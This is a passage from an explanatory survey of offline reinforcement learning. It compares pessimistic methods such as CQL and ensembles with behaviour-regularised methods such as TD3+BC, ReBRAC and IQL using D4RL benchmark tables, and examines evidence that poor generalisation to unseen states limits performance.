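| Ant in large maze, fixed start and goal pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
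| Walker2d, random and expert data mixed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, demonstrations and clone | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL's largest gains came on mazes that require stitching and on data that mixes good and bad behaviour. On data from a single policy, it was usually about as good as the best earlier method. It also did well with little data. Trained on 1% of the logs from an online agent playing the Atari game Q*bert, it scored about 14,000, while the better of two rival methods scored 384. With 10% of the logs, it trailed a rival on two of five games.

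These results strongly suggest that earlier methods had not solved the problem of unseen actions, but they do not show that lower values were the only reason for CQL's gains. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table, CQL's policy maximises the return in a model built from the logs, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. CQL is therefore also a form of behaviour regularisation, and its scores do not show how much each effect contributed. Kumar and colleagues applied the penalty only in logged states, so CQL does not penalise unseen ones.

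### Penalties from disagreement between networks

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of Q-networks on the same data. Their estimates tend to be close for actions in the logs and to differ more for other actions. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses this in SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic with N Q-networks. SAC-N uses the lowest of the N estimates both to compute its targets and to train its policy.

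If the networks' estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. Suppose the estimates from ten networks have a standard deviation of 0.1 for a logged action and 1 for an unseen one. SAC-N then lowers the first action's value by about 0.16 and the second's by about 1.6. Unlike CQL, it can leave an unseen action's value almost unchanged if the networks agree on it.

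The penalty grows slowly with the number of networks, so strong pessimism takes a lot of computation. On the Hopper tasks, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks, consistent with the earlier finding that 20 were too few. An and colleagues found that the networks often extrapolated in the same direction, so their agreement did not mean they were right. Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that makes the networks' values change differently as the action moves away from the logged one, and it needed fewer than 50 networks on the same tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the need for large ensembles as SAC-N's main practical drawback.

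On 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, against 73.7 for CQL when An and colleagues reran it. Both ensemble methods chose actions further from the data than CQL did, so their higher scores did not come from copying the data more closely. SAC-N, which relies on the minimum alone, was less reliable on a small dataset. With 5,000 steps of human demonstrations of turning a pen, it scored 9.5, against 35.2 for CQL and 52.1 for EDAC. CQL's published score on this task was 55.8, but it came from a variant of the algorithm, and An and colleagues could not fully reproduce CQL's published results on the robot-hand tasks.

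### Milder forms of pessimism

Ensemble methods could depart further from the data than CQL and still score higher. Other researchers concluded that CQL and similar methods were too pessimistic, and tried to lower fewer value estimates, or lower them by less.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an unseen action's value only has to be lower than that of the best action in the data, so that the policy will not choose it. Suppose the logged actions in a state are worth 5 and 3. CQL may push an unseen action's value far below both, and the network may lower the values of similar logged actions too. Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ) instead trains the unseen action towards a value just below 5.

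To find this value, MCQ trains a second network to imitate the behaviour policy, draws ten actions from it and takes the highest Q-value among them. Lyu and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy when values are stored in a table and the behaviour policy is known. The practical version depends on how accurately the network imitates the behaviour policy. If the network misplaces 1% of the probability, their bound still allows the target to be too high by about 18% of the largest possible value, although the experiments showed no such overestimation.

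The next table compares these methods on the 15 locomotion datasets that both studies used. The first column's averages leave out three datasets that only An and colleagues tested.

| Method | Tests by An and colleagues | Tests by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| CQL | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| MCQ | – | 79.2 |
| SAC-N | 82.5 | – |
| EDAC | 82.9 | – |

MCQ's advantage came almost entirely from the 12 datasets that were not purely expert, where it averaged 72.8, against 59.1 for CQL and 59.9 for implicit Q-learning. On the three expert datasets, MCQ and implicit Q-learning both scored about 105, and CQL scored about 100. This pattern would be expected if excessive pessimism had kept the other methods from improving on the data, since expert data leave little to improve. But Lyu and colleagues tuned the strength of MCQ's penalty for each task and ran CQL from its official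 code, so part of the gap may be due to tuning. MCQ's own value estimates also collapsed when the penalty was too strong.

Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed the problem more directly by using CQL to evaluate fixed policies on a pendulum and comparing its estimates with the actual returns. In one test, the data covered all actions evenly and the policy chose actions close to zero, so every action it took had ample data and needed no penalty. CQL still greatly underestimated the values of those actions and overestimated the values of others, and a larger α made both errors worse.

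Yeom and colleagues' method reduces the penalty in states where the data contain enough of the policy's actions. It gives each action the policy might take a factor based on the action's density in the data. The factor is 1, meaning the full penalty, if the density is below a threshold, and a quarter if the density is four times the threshold. The method then averages these factors over the policy's actions. The user can lower the threshold when there is more data, so the penalty can reflect the amount of data, which CQL's does not. In the pendulum tests, this removed much of the unnecessary bias but kept the penalty where the policy's actions were rare in the data. Yeom and colleagues proved that a large enough α still gives a lower bound on the policy's value, with a smaller average penalty than CQL's.

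A third approach relies on the network's ability to interpolate. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) lowers values only for actions far from the data and leaves nearby ones to the network. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, go further and train the values of nearby unseen actions towards those of logged ones. They consider this safe within and close to the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the logged state-action pairs. They show theoretically that, under certain assumptions, the update can correct values that are too low or too high. They report more accurate values than a method that holds the policy close to the data, and higher D4RL scores than earlier methods.

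An action within the hull can still be unsafe. Suppose the logs show a robot passing a pillar on the left and on the right. The average of those two actions steers it straight into the pillar. Yao and colleagues' update therefore also requires a logged action close to the unseen one, and how close depends on how sharply the true values change. For a walking robot, a slightly different push on a joint may have almost the same value. When a gripper is about to close on an object, a difference of a few millimetres can determine whether it succeeds, so a value taken from a nearby action may be badly wrong.

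## The case for keeping the policy close to the data

A wrong action value does harm only when an offline program uses it, either in the targets that train the Q-function or in choosing actions. In the looping state, the value of the logged action a rose to 9.9 only because its target used the overestimated value of the unseen action b. If the program may choose only a, the target becomes 0.99 × Q(a), and Q(a) settles at its true value of 0. The network's value for b is still too high, but no target or decision depends on it any more.

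Behaviour regularisation keeps the policy close to the data by restricting it directly, whereas pessimism changes the values so that the policy will avoid unseen actions. Fujimoto and colleagues, who proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), argued that closeness to the data has to come before any other goal, because without nearby data a program can't judge an action's value or the state it leads to. They proved that, for small deterministic tasks, Q-learning restricted to the logged steps does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. Unlike the guarantees for pessimism, this one needs no estimate of how large the errors are.

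### The best policy under a closeness penalty

A milder restriction lets the policy depart from the data at a price. In a single state, the policy π then maximises:

average of Q(a) under π − β × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_b(a))

Here π_b is the behaviour policy and β is the strength of the penalty (in the CQL formulas, β stood for the behaviour policy). The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far π is from π_b. It is 0 if the two policies agree and infinite if π takes an action that π_b never takes.

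At the best π, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. The derivative for each action, Q(a) − β log(π(a)/π_b(a)) − β, must therefore be the same for all of them. Rearranging gives:

π(a) = π_b(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Recent methods still start from this formula, among them the one that Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, propose.

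Suppose the behaviour policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.23, so the policy still mostly copies the data. With β = 0.25, they are about 0.14 and 0.86. The two actions become equally likely at a β of about 0.46. The policy approaches the best logged action as β falls towards 0, and a clone of the behaviour policy as β grows.

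An action that π_b never takes keeps a probability of 0, whatever its estimated value. In practice, the program has to estimate π_b with a network, which may give such an action a small probability. Suppose the network gives a third action 0.1%, and the Q-function wrongly assigns that action a value of 10. With β = 1, the formula gives it about 87% of the new policy. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of π_b is, and it weakens as β falls.

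### Choosing among likely actions

BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the logs for a given state. It draws several candidates from this model, uses a second network to shift each one within a small range, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. It computes the training targets with the same procedure, so they rarely involve actions unlike those in the logs.

SfBC, short for "selecting from behaviour candidates", leaves out the second network. It draws N actions from a cloned policy and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which is called best-of-N sampling. In the example with two actions, one draw finds the better action 10% of the time, five draws 41% and 22 draws 90%. A larger N therefore acts much like a smaller β, but best-of-N sampling has the advantage that it can raise an action's probability at most N-fold. With ten draws, an action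 to which the clone gives 0.1% is chosen at most about 1% of the time, however badly the Q-function overrates it. However, Zhou and colleagues note that drawing enough candidates can take a prohibitive amount of computation when actions have many dimensions.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested this kind of selection under the name Easy BCQ. On D4RL logs from a Hopper robot's training run, picking the best of a clone's suggested actions scored 77.3, compared with 21.2 for the clone alone.

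BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, relaxes the requirement further. They called matching the behaviour policy's probabilities "overly restrictive". If the behaviour policy chooses among ten actions at random, a policy with similar probabilities also acts at random, even though the data would be enough to identify the best action. BEAR instead aims to match the *support*, the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with at least some minimum probability. In the example with two actions, a minimum of 0.05 lets the policy take the better action every time, while a minimum of 0.2 excludes that action.

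Kumar and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a bound on how far the learned policy's value can end up from the best possible one:

γCδ/(1 − γ)² + κ/(1 − γ)

In the first term, δ is the average error that one round of updates makes in the logged states, and C measures how much more often the allowed policies could visit some states than those states appear in the data. In the second term, κ is the value lost because the restriction excludes better actions. A wider set of allowed policies raises C and lowers κ. With a discount of 0.99, the multipliers on the two terms are 9,900 and 100, so the bound favours a tight restriction unless the errors are small or the excluded actions are very good.

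### Penalties and the cloning term

In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) asked which parts of these designs mattered. Their framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC), subtracts a penalty for the learned policy's distance from the behaviour policy. The penalty can apply only in training the policy, or also in the Q-function's targets, where it lowers a state's value if the policy later departs from the data. They collected five datasets of a million steps each for each of four simulated robots, using half-trained policies with different amounts of noise.

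Most of the refinements were unnecessary. Four ways of measuring the distance between policies gave similar results, and none was consistently best. Adding the penalty to the targets as well helped slightly. A penalty of fixed strength did a little better than BEAR's automatic adjustment. The policy almost never satisfied BEAR's constraint, so the adjustment kept raising the strength during training and BEAR in effect applied a large penalty.

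Wu and colleagues also found no clear benefit from matching support. They suggested that noise in the logging policy adds more variety to the states visited than to the actions taken in any one state. They expected matching support to matter more in small state spaces, where the logs hold many actions for each state.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the idea to a single added term. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Their version, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise:

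λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first part raises the value of the policy's action, and the second trains the policy to copy the logged action a. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that one setting can work across tasks with different rewards. If that average is 100, λ is 0.025. For a one-dimensional action, the best compromise between the two parts differs from the logged action by λ/2 times the slope of the Q-function. With this λ, a slope of 8 moves the action by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

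Adding the same term to DDPG gives DDPG+BC. Researchers also use the name for extracting a policy this way from a Q-function learned by another method.

Penalising the policy for moving away from the data does not guarantee reliable value estimates. *BRAC+*, a 2021 refinement of BRAC, proves that under mild assumptions Q-values can still diverge when the updates keep the policy close to the data. It adds a penalty on the slope of the Q-function to prevent this.

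### Learning only from logged actions

A program can also learn without using the value of any unseen action. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) introduced a form of cloning (AWR) that gives each logged action a weight of exp(A/β). The *advantage* A is how much better the action did than the average in that state. In the example, the average value is 1.1, so the advantages are −0.1 for the worse action and 0.9 for the better one. With β = 0.25, each logged instance of the better action gets about 55 times the weight of an instance of the worse one. The worse action appears nine times as often in the logs, so the better action ends up with a probability of 86%, exactly as in the KL solution.

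AWR is simple because every step is supervised learning. But it can only reweight the logged actions, whereas DDPG+BC can move to a slightly better action nearby. Park and colleagues later tested this difference using the same value functions for both methods.

The weights still need values, and the safest to learn are those of the behaviour policy itself. The update, named *SARSA* after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action that the logs record next:

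Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

One-step SARSA finishes learning these values and then improves the policy once. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared it with an iterative method that keeps re-estimating the values as the policy changes. The table gives D4RL scores for their own implementations of both methods, with the same KL penalty.

| Task and data | Cloning | One improvement step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
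| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 42.1 | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 49.8 | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert mixed | 48.1 | 102.1 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 2.2 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

They attributed the iterative method's losses to two problems: the data contain little information about a policy that has moved away from them, and each round of improvement exploits the errors left by the previous one. Repeated improvement did better on random data, which cover a broad range of actions and for which the behaviour policy's own values are a poor guide.

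The maze from the start shows how a single step of policy improvement can miss a better route. At junction B, nine in ten drives went into the dead end, so SARSA values B at only 0.09 and the move from A to B at 0.081. If the logs also show a route from A to a lesser exit, worth 0.2, one-step SARSA takes that route, although going to B and then turning correctly would earn 0.81.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is designed to find the better route without using unseen actions. It trains a second network, V(s), towards the Q-values of the logged actions in each state. IQL weights the squared error by τ when a Q-value is above V and by 1 − τ when it is below, which makes V an *expectile* of those Q-values. With τ = 0.5, V is their average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of them. At B, the logged actions are worth 0 and 0.9. With τ = 0.9, V(B) is 0.45, so moving from A to B is worth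 about 0.41, which is more than the lesser exit.

IQL then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. This separates good luck from good decisions, because Q still averages over chance outcomes and only V favours the better actions. IQL trains its policy with AWR. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups IQL with the one-step methods, but notes that its value updates already aim to improve on the behaviour policy.

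### How simple methods won acceptance

In Fujimoto and Gu's comparison on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 65.3, compared with 39.7 for behaviour cloning, 51.0 for CQL and 65.0 for Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate behaviour-regularised method. They ran CQL from its authors' code, which scored below the published results. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC and over four hours for CQL. Without the cloning term, TD3+BC failed on almost everything except some random datasets. Fujimoto and Gu also showed that CQL's scores dropped sharply on many tasks when they removed several changes to its networks and training that had little to do with pessimism.

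Later methods beat these scores, often with larger networks and other small changes. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) added such changes to TD3+BC to make ReBRAC. ReBRAC uses a third hidden layer and *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the Q-network. It also includes a cloning penalty in the Q-function's targets, whose strength is set separately. It uses larger training batches for locomotion and a discount of 0.999 for the ant mazes. ReBRAC averaged 81.2 on locomotion, 76.8 on the ant mazes and 58.6 on the robot-hand tasks. IQL, tuned the same way, averaged 72.9, 58.3 and 53.4.

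They then removed one change at a time. These scores come from a separate set of training runs.

| Version | Locomotion | Ant mazes | Robot hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No cloning term for the policy | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No cloning penalty in the targets | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| One layer fewer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
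| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |

The second row is the best single piece of evidence for behaviour regularisation. ReBRAC without the policy's cloning term kept every other improvement, including a penalty in the targets, and still failed on most tasks. But its predecessor, TD3+BC, already had that term, so the term cannot explain ReBRAC's lead. The lead came from the other changes combined, and on the ant mazes the discount change alone accounted for more than 50 points. Much of the progress that papers credited to new constraints may have come from details like these.

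TD3+BC remains in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 textbook, teaches it as a simple and strong baseline.

### Policies that can represent several choices

In the pillar example, the cloning term in TD3+BC steers the policy into the pillar, because a policy with one output per state minimises the squared error by averaging the logged routes to the left and right. The Q-function may push the policy to one side, but the cloning term pulls it back towards the average.

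Diffusion and flow models avoid this because they can represent both choices. They turn random noise into an action over a series of small steps. Diffusion Q-learning (2022) keeps the objective of TD3+BC but replaces its simple policy with a diffusion model. In *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, Nguyen and Yoo (2025) describe it as a strong baseline, but say it is slow and sometimes unstable because the gradient of the Q-function has to pass back through every step.

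Newer methods try to avoid that extra computation. Park and others (2025) clone the data with a flow model, then train a second policy to reproduce the flow model's actions in a single step while raising their value. Nguyen and Yoo train one model to predict the average direction from noise to action, so it can generate actions in one step without a second policy. They report higher D4RL scores than diffusion Q-learning and their other baselines. Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose Q-guided flow, which leaves the cloned policy unchanged and applies the Q-function only at test time.

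These methods let the policy imitate the data more accurately, but they still rely on imitation to limit the Q-function's errors. They also still have a setting that balances imitation against maximising the Q-value. Nguyen and Yoo's baseline, diffusion Q-learning, scales this setting by the average size of the Q-values, as TD3+BC does.

### Poor data and the strength of the constraint

One objection is that a policy tied to bad data will also be bad. Random data are the hardest case for a cloning term, because the policy doesn't need protection from unseen actions but the term still pulls it towards the average of all actions. In TD3+BC's original tests on random HalfCheetah data, TD3+BC scored 10.2 and CQL scored 21.7.

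Defenders can reply that the constraint was too strong. When Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC for each dataset, it scored 30.9 on random HalfCheetah data, about the same as a published CQL score of 31.1. This answers the objection only if the user can find the right strength, which differs between datasets. Fujimoto and Gu saw little change when they varied their setting of 2.5 between 2 and 3. But scores fell on some tasks at 1, which gives more weight to imitation, and on others at 4, which gives more weight to the Q-function.

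Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested a much wider range of settings on nine locomotion datasets. TD3+BC averaged 66.6 at settings up to 3, 41.9 between 3 and 20, and 19.3 between 20 and 80. They then replaced the single policy with a chain of four, in which the first stays close to the data and each later one stays close to the policy before it. They deployed only the last policy, which averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 over the same three ranges.

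The gain probably comes from using different policies for training and deployment. Only the first policy supplies actions for the Q-function's targets, and it stays closer to the data than the TD3+BC policy does, while the deployed policy ends up further away. Tying each later policy to its immediate predecessor seems to matter less, since a control test that tied them all to the first policy did about as well on average. This suggests that a program can compute its training targets with a policy close to the data and still deploy one that departs further from it, so a poor behaviour policy need not limit the final policy as tightly as a single constraint implies. The chain still failed at the weakest constraints, and it did worse than TD3+BC on one of the nine datasets.

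### What tuning costs

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the regularisation strength by running trained policies in the simulator and keeping the setting that scored best. A hospital or factory that uses offline RL to avoid such trials cannot freely tune the strength this way, and its logs offer little help. Wu and colleagues found that higher learned Q-values did not reliably go with better performance, even when the values had not diverged. They also warned that reusing one penalty's best settings for another had led them to wrong conclusions about which penalty was better.

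Tarasov and colleagues estimated the score a user could expect without tuning the settings first. The table gives the average best score after trying one or ten policies trained with randomly chosen settings.

| Tasks | IQL, one | IQL, ten | ReBRAC, one | ReBRAC, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 65.0 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 75.6 |
| Ant mazes | 29.8 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 79.9 |
| Robot hand | 53.1 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 58.6 |

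IQL is the better choice on two of the three groups when only one policy can be tried in the environment. ReBRAC leads on those two groups only after several policies have been tested.

Even these figures are calculated as if users learn a policy's true average score when they try it. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argued that real tests give one noisy result at a time, and that published comparisons are often unfair because studies do different, unreported amounts of tuning. They trained 20 policies per algorithm with settings drawn from a fixed range. They then simulated a user who must divide a limited number of test episodes among eight of these policies before choosing one.

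More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, some ReBRAC policies scored lower than others on average but higher in their best episode, so one of them could easily look best after each policy had run for a single episode.

No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first at one or more testing budgets on five of them and IQL on four, and Jackson and colleagues recommended these two as baselines. When they replaced ReBRAC's plain cloning term with AWR's weighted one, the new method beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and did worse at every budget on one.

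The tuning problem is therefore more a reason to doubt the published scores than to doubt behaviour regularisation itself. Pessimistic methods also need their strength tuned, and the two algorithms that held up best when Jackson and colleagues accounted for the testing needed for tuning both keep the policy close to the data.

### Uneven results from one episode to the next

Fujimoto and Gu noticed another problem with every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC. A policy trained offline could do well on average over ten test episodes and still do very badly in some of them, while policies that TD3 had trained online did about equally well in all ten. Randomness in the policy could not be the reason, since TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state.

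Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the policies generalised poorly to states missing from the data, as cloned policies do. None of the constraints above acts on states directly. In the bound for BEAR, the factor C is not finite if an allowed policy can reach a state that the data never visit. A rule about which actions to take in logged states does not help a robot that has left those states. Fujimoto and Gu did not solve the problem, but called it critical for the field to study.

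## The case that unseen states limit performance

Fujimoto and Gu suspected, but could not confirm, that their policies were failing in states missing from the data. In 2024, Park and colleagues tried to measure the problem by examining where current offline RL methods lose performance. They concluded that the value function was often not the main cause.

### Three places to lose performance

They divided the possible causes into value learning, policy extraction and generalisation. In the maze, if value learning failed, the Q-function would rate the dead end at junction B above the way to the exit. If policy extraction failed, the values would be right but the policy would still follow the nine drives into the dead end. If generalisation failed, the policy would be right on every logged square, but the robot would reach a square that no drive visited and turn the wrong way.

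Any shortfall must come from at least one of values, extraction and generalisation, because a program that got all three exactly right would act optimally. These categories can overlap in practice. For example, a Q-function also has to generalise to unseen states, and an error there could count as a failure of either values or generalisation.

Pessimism and behaviour regularisation mostly govern which action a policy takes in logged states. Park and colleagues argued that current methods may already choose actions in those states about as well as the data allow. They suggested that the remaining differences between methods may come from how each one happens to affect behaviour in new states, "which very few methods explicitly control".

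This is compatible with the theory of pessimism, because Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the data cover the states along the best route. Park and colleagues claim that this condition often fails in practice. They also accept that no method can guarantee good behaviour in arbitrary unseen states without broader data or some assumption about the task's structure.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, soon cited their study when calling generalisation to unseen states "the main bottleneck" for current offline methods. But in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, the same group (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) blamed long horizons for the failure of offline RL to improve with much larger datasets.

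### How a policy leaves the data

A policy can reach states outside the data through a series of small mistakes. Suppose a robot in the logs always walks within 20 centimetres of the centre line of a corridor, and the learned policy pushes it one centimetre too far left at every step. Starting from the centre line, the robot reaches the edge of the recorded states after 20 steps. Beyond that edge, its mistakes can compound as in the H² bound for behaviour cloning.

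Chance can also lead a policy to states missing from the logs, even if the policy makes no mistakes. If a robot slips badly once in a thousand moves on average, there is a 61% chance that a log of 500 moves contains no such slip. A robot that then runs for 1,000 moves has a 63% chance of slipping at least once, and may land in a position that the logs do not cover.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, describe several other ways a policy can reach unseen states. It may take an unseen action that leads to a new state, start a task from a position outside the data, or run in an environment that has changed since the logs were made. They also plotted the steps taken by Hopper policies trained with two earlier methods, which learn a simulator from the logs and penalise uncertain predictions. The simulated steps stayed close to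 the logged ones, but in the actual task the policies reached states outside the data.

Better value estimates can make generalisation more important, because improving on the behaviour policy can lead to states with less data. For example, a policy that always turns correctly at junction B will always continue onto a stretch that only one drive recorded, so a small deviation there is more likely to take it into an unseen state.

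### Measuring errors in familiar and visited states

To find out where policies go wrong, Park and colleagues compared them with an expert policy π*. They used the average squared difference between the two policies' actions:

average of (π(s) − π*(s))²

They calculated this average over three sets of states:

- The *training error* covers the logged states used for training, from 95% of the trajectories.
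- The *validation error* covers the states in the other 5%, which the program did not train on.
- The *evaluation error* covers the states that the policy visits when it runs in the environment.

A validation error far above the training error is a sign of overfitting. An evaluation error far above the validation error means the policy matches the expert less closely in the states it reaches than in states like those in the data.

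The researchers trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. In two tasks, an ant-like robot had to cross a medium or a large maze. In another, a robot arm had to complete four kitchen jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. In the other three, a robot hand had to turn a pen, hammer a nail or open a door. Offline training lasted a million steps for the mazes and 500,000 for the other tasks. Online training then brought the total to two million steps, with the agent taking one action in the environment per training step. The researchers ran each task with eight different random seeds.

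The online trials should show what limited the offline policy. If it was still choosing badly in logged states because some action values were wrong, trying those actions should correct the values and lower the training and validation errors. If its main problem was behaviour in unseen states, the evaluation error should fall while the other two stay about the same.

In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error improved, while the training and validation errors often stayed completely flat. The evaluation error also predicted the policy's return better than the other two did. Park and colleagues concluded that current methods may already learn very good policies for the states the data cover, and that performance depends mainly on how well those policies generalise to the states they visit.

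The result also suggests another explanation for Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that the passive agent improved greatly when given some data from its own play. Such play tests untried actions, but it also supplies the states that the agent's policy reaches, so either could have caused the improvement.

### The same information in a different form

A separate experiment removed the value function altogether. Park and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train an ant to reach any requested goal in the large maze. They trained one policy on the ordinary description of the robot's state, which consists of two coordinates for its position and 27 numbers for its body. For another policy, they replaced each coordinate with 32 numbers:

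x̃ᵢ = tanh((x − xᵢ)/δ)

The centres xᵢ are evenly spaced across the maze, a distance δ apart, which is about 1.3 units along the x-axis. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the robot starts at one centre and moves a distance δ towards larger x, the number for that centre rises from 0 to 0.76. The numbers for distant centres stay close to −1 or 1. This is similar to dividing the maze into narrow strips with soft edges.

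This transformation adds no information, because the original coordinates can be recovered exactly from the new numbers. The two policies had nearly identical training and validation errors, but the policy with the new description had a lower evaluation error and a substantially higher return.

Cloning uses no values, so neither learning values nor extracting a policy from them can explain the difference. This makes the experiment the study's cleanest evidence that two policies can fit the data equally well and still perform very differently. One possible reason is that a network given raw coordinates tends to treat nearby positions alike, even if they are on opposite sides of a wall. The new description makes it easier to learn different actions for them.

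The experiment covers only one maze and one transformation, which the researchers designed knowing that position mattered. It shows that generalisation can decide performance, but not how much performance an ordinary offline RL agent loses to poor generalisation.

Some later work also links generalisation to how a program stores what it has learned. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers programs that group similar states together. If new starting positions lead such a program to groups it rarely saw in training, its estimates there will be poor. Having fewer groups makes this less likely. Park and colleagues' description merges no states, so its benefit must come from how the network generalises between them. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that pessimism's effect in new environments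 depends more on whether it respects the task's symmetries than on how strong it is.

### What a flat error can hide

The training and validation errors could be flat because the policy was already close to optimal in logged states, or they could be flat but high. The axes of the published plots give a rough idea of the levels, with scores on D4RL's scale.

| Task | Expert used for comparison | Approximate range of the error plots | Approximate scores |
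|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | RL policy trained until it stopped improving | 0 to 0.2 | up to about 100 |
| Ant, large maze | RL policy trained until it stopped improving | 0 to 0.2 | above 50 at best |
| Kitchen | RL policy trained until it stopped improving | 0 to 0.3 | above 50 at best |
| Pen | D4RL's own expert | 1.2 to 1.4 | above 50 at best |
| Hammer | D4RL's own expert | 0.15 to 0.20 | about 10 or less |
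| Door | D4RL's own expert | 0.20 to 0.35 | below 10 |

The claim that policies behave near-optimally in logged states is most plausible for the mazes and the kitchen, where the errors are on scales that start at zero. It is much weaker for the hammer and the door, where the policies scored far below an expert even after online training and none of their errors came close to zero.

The pen's errors are harder to interpret because the formula leaves unclear whether the squared differences are summed or averaged over the hand's 24 controls. If they are summed, an error of 1.3 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.23 per control, on a scale from −1 to 1. If they are averaged, the typical difference is about 1.14, which is larger than the difference between two actions picked at random.

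A policy with a large error can still perform well, however. In the pillar example, suppose the expert passes on the right with a steering action of 0.5. A policy that passes on the left with −0.5 does just as well but has a squared error of 1, while one that drives straight into the pillar has an error of only 0.25. Park and colleagues acknowledged that their measure can be misleading if several different actions are equally good or if the expert is not close to optimal, but they still found a strong correlation between evaluation error and performance. They suggested that future work could compare the values of the actions instead, which would rate both ways round the pillar as equally good.

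The choice of expert could also make the agents' errors look smaller than they are. For the mazes, the researchers trained an expert from starting points all over the maze so that it would act well anywhere. But this expert and the kitchen expert both came from offline training followed by online trials, so they may behave like the agents in some ways.

### Whether the extraction method kept the error flat

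The agents extracted their policies with AWR, the weighted form of cloning. This alone could have kept the training error flat. Suppose the logs contain a state only once, with an action of 0.3, and the expert would choose 0.8. AWR can give this step a large or small weight, but it always trains the policy towards 0.3. The squared error in this state is then 0.25, however accurate the values become.

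In tasks with continuous states, almost every logged state occurs only once. The network can still learn from better actions in similar states, but only from actions in the logs. Park and colleagues noted that when the network is expressive and each state is unique, AWR could in theory memorise the logged actions and become ordinary cloning. In other experiments in the study, they found that AWR often failed to make full use of the values.

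A flat training error may therefore mean that AWR could not improve the policy in those states, even though a better policy was possible. If the experiment were repeated with DDPG+BC, which can move beyond the logged actions, and the training error still stayed flat, the case for near-optimal behaviour in logged states would be much stronger.

Online trials may also provide little information about many of the logged states. An ant learning to reach one goal gathers most of its new experience along its own route, but the maze logs include trips to many other places, where there is little reason for the policy to change. The policy's average error over the logs could then stay flat even if it still had much room to improve in those places.

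These objections weaken the claim that policies are already near-optimal in logged states, but they do not explain the improvement in the states that the agents visited. The agents used AWR throughout, yet new trials reduced their evaluation error and often raised their scores. Experience in the states that the policy reaches was therefore valuable, even if errors remained elsewhere.

### Visited states are not always unseen

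The evaluation error is measured across every state that a policy visits, including those the logs cover well. An error in a familiar state can therefore produce the same pattern as an error in an unseen one.

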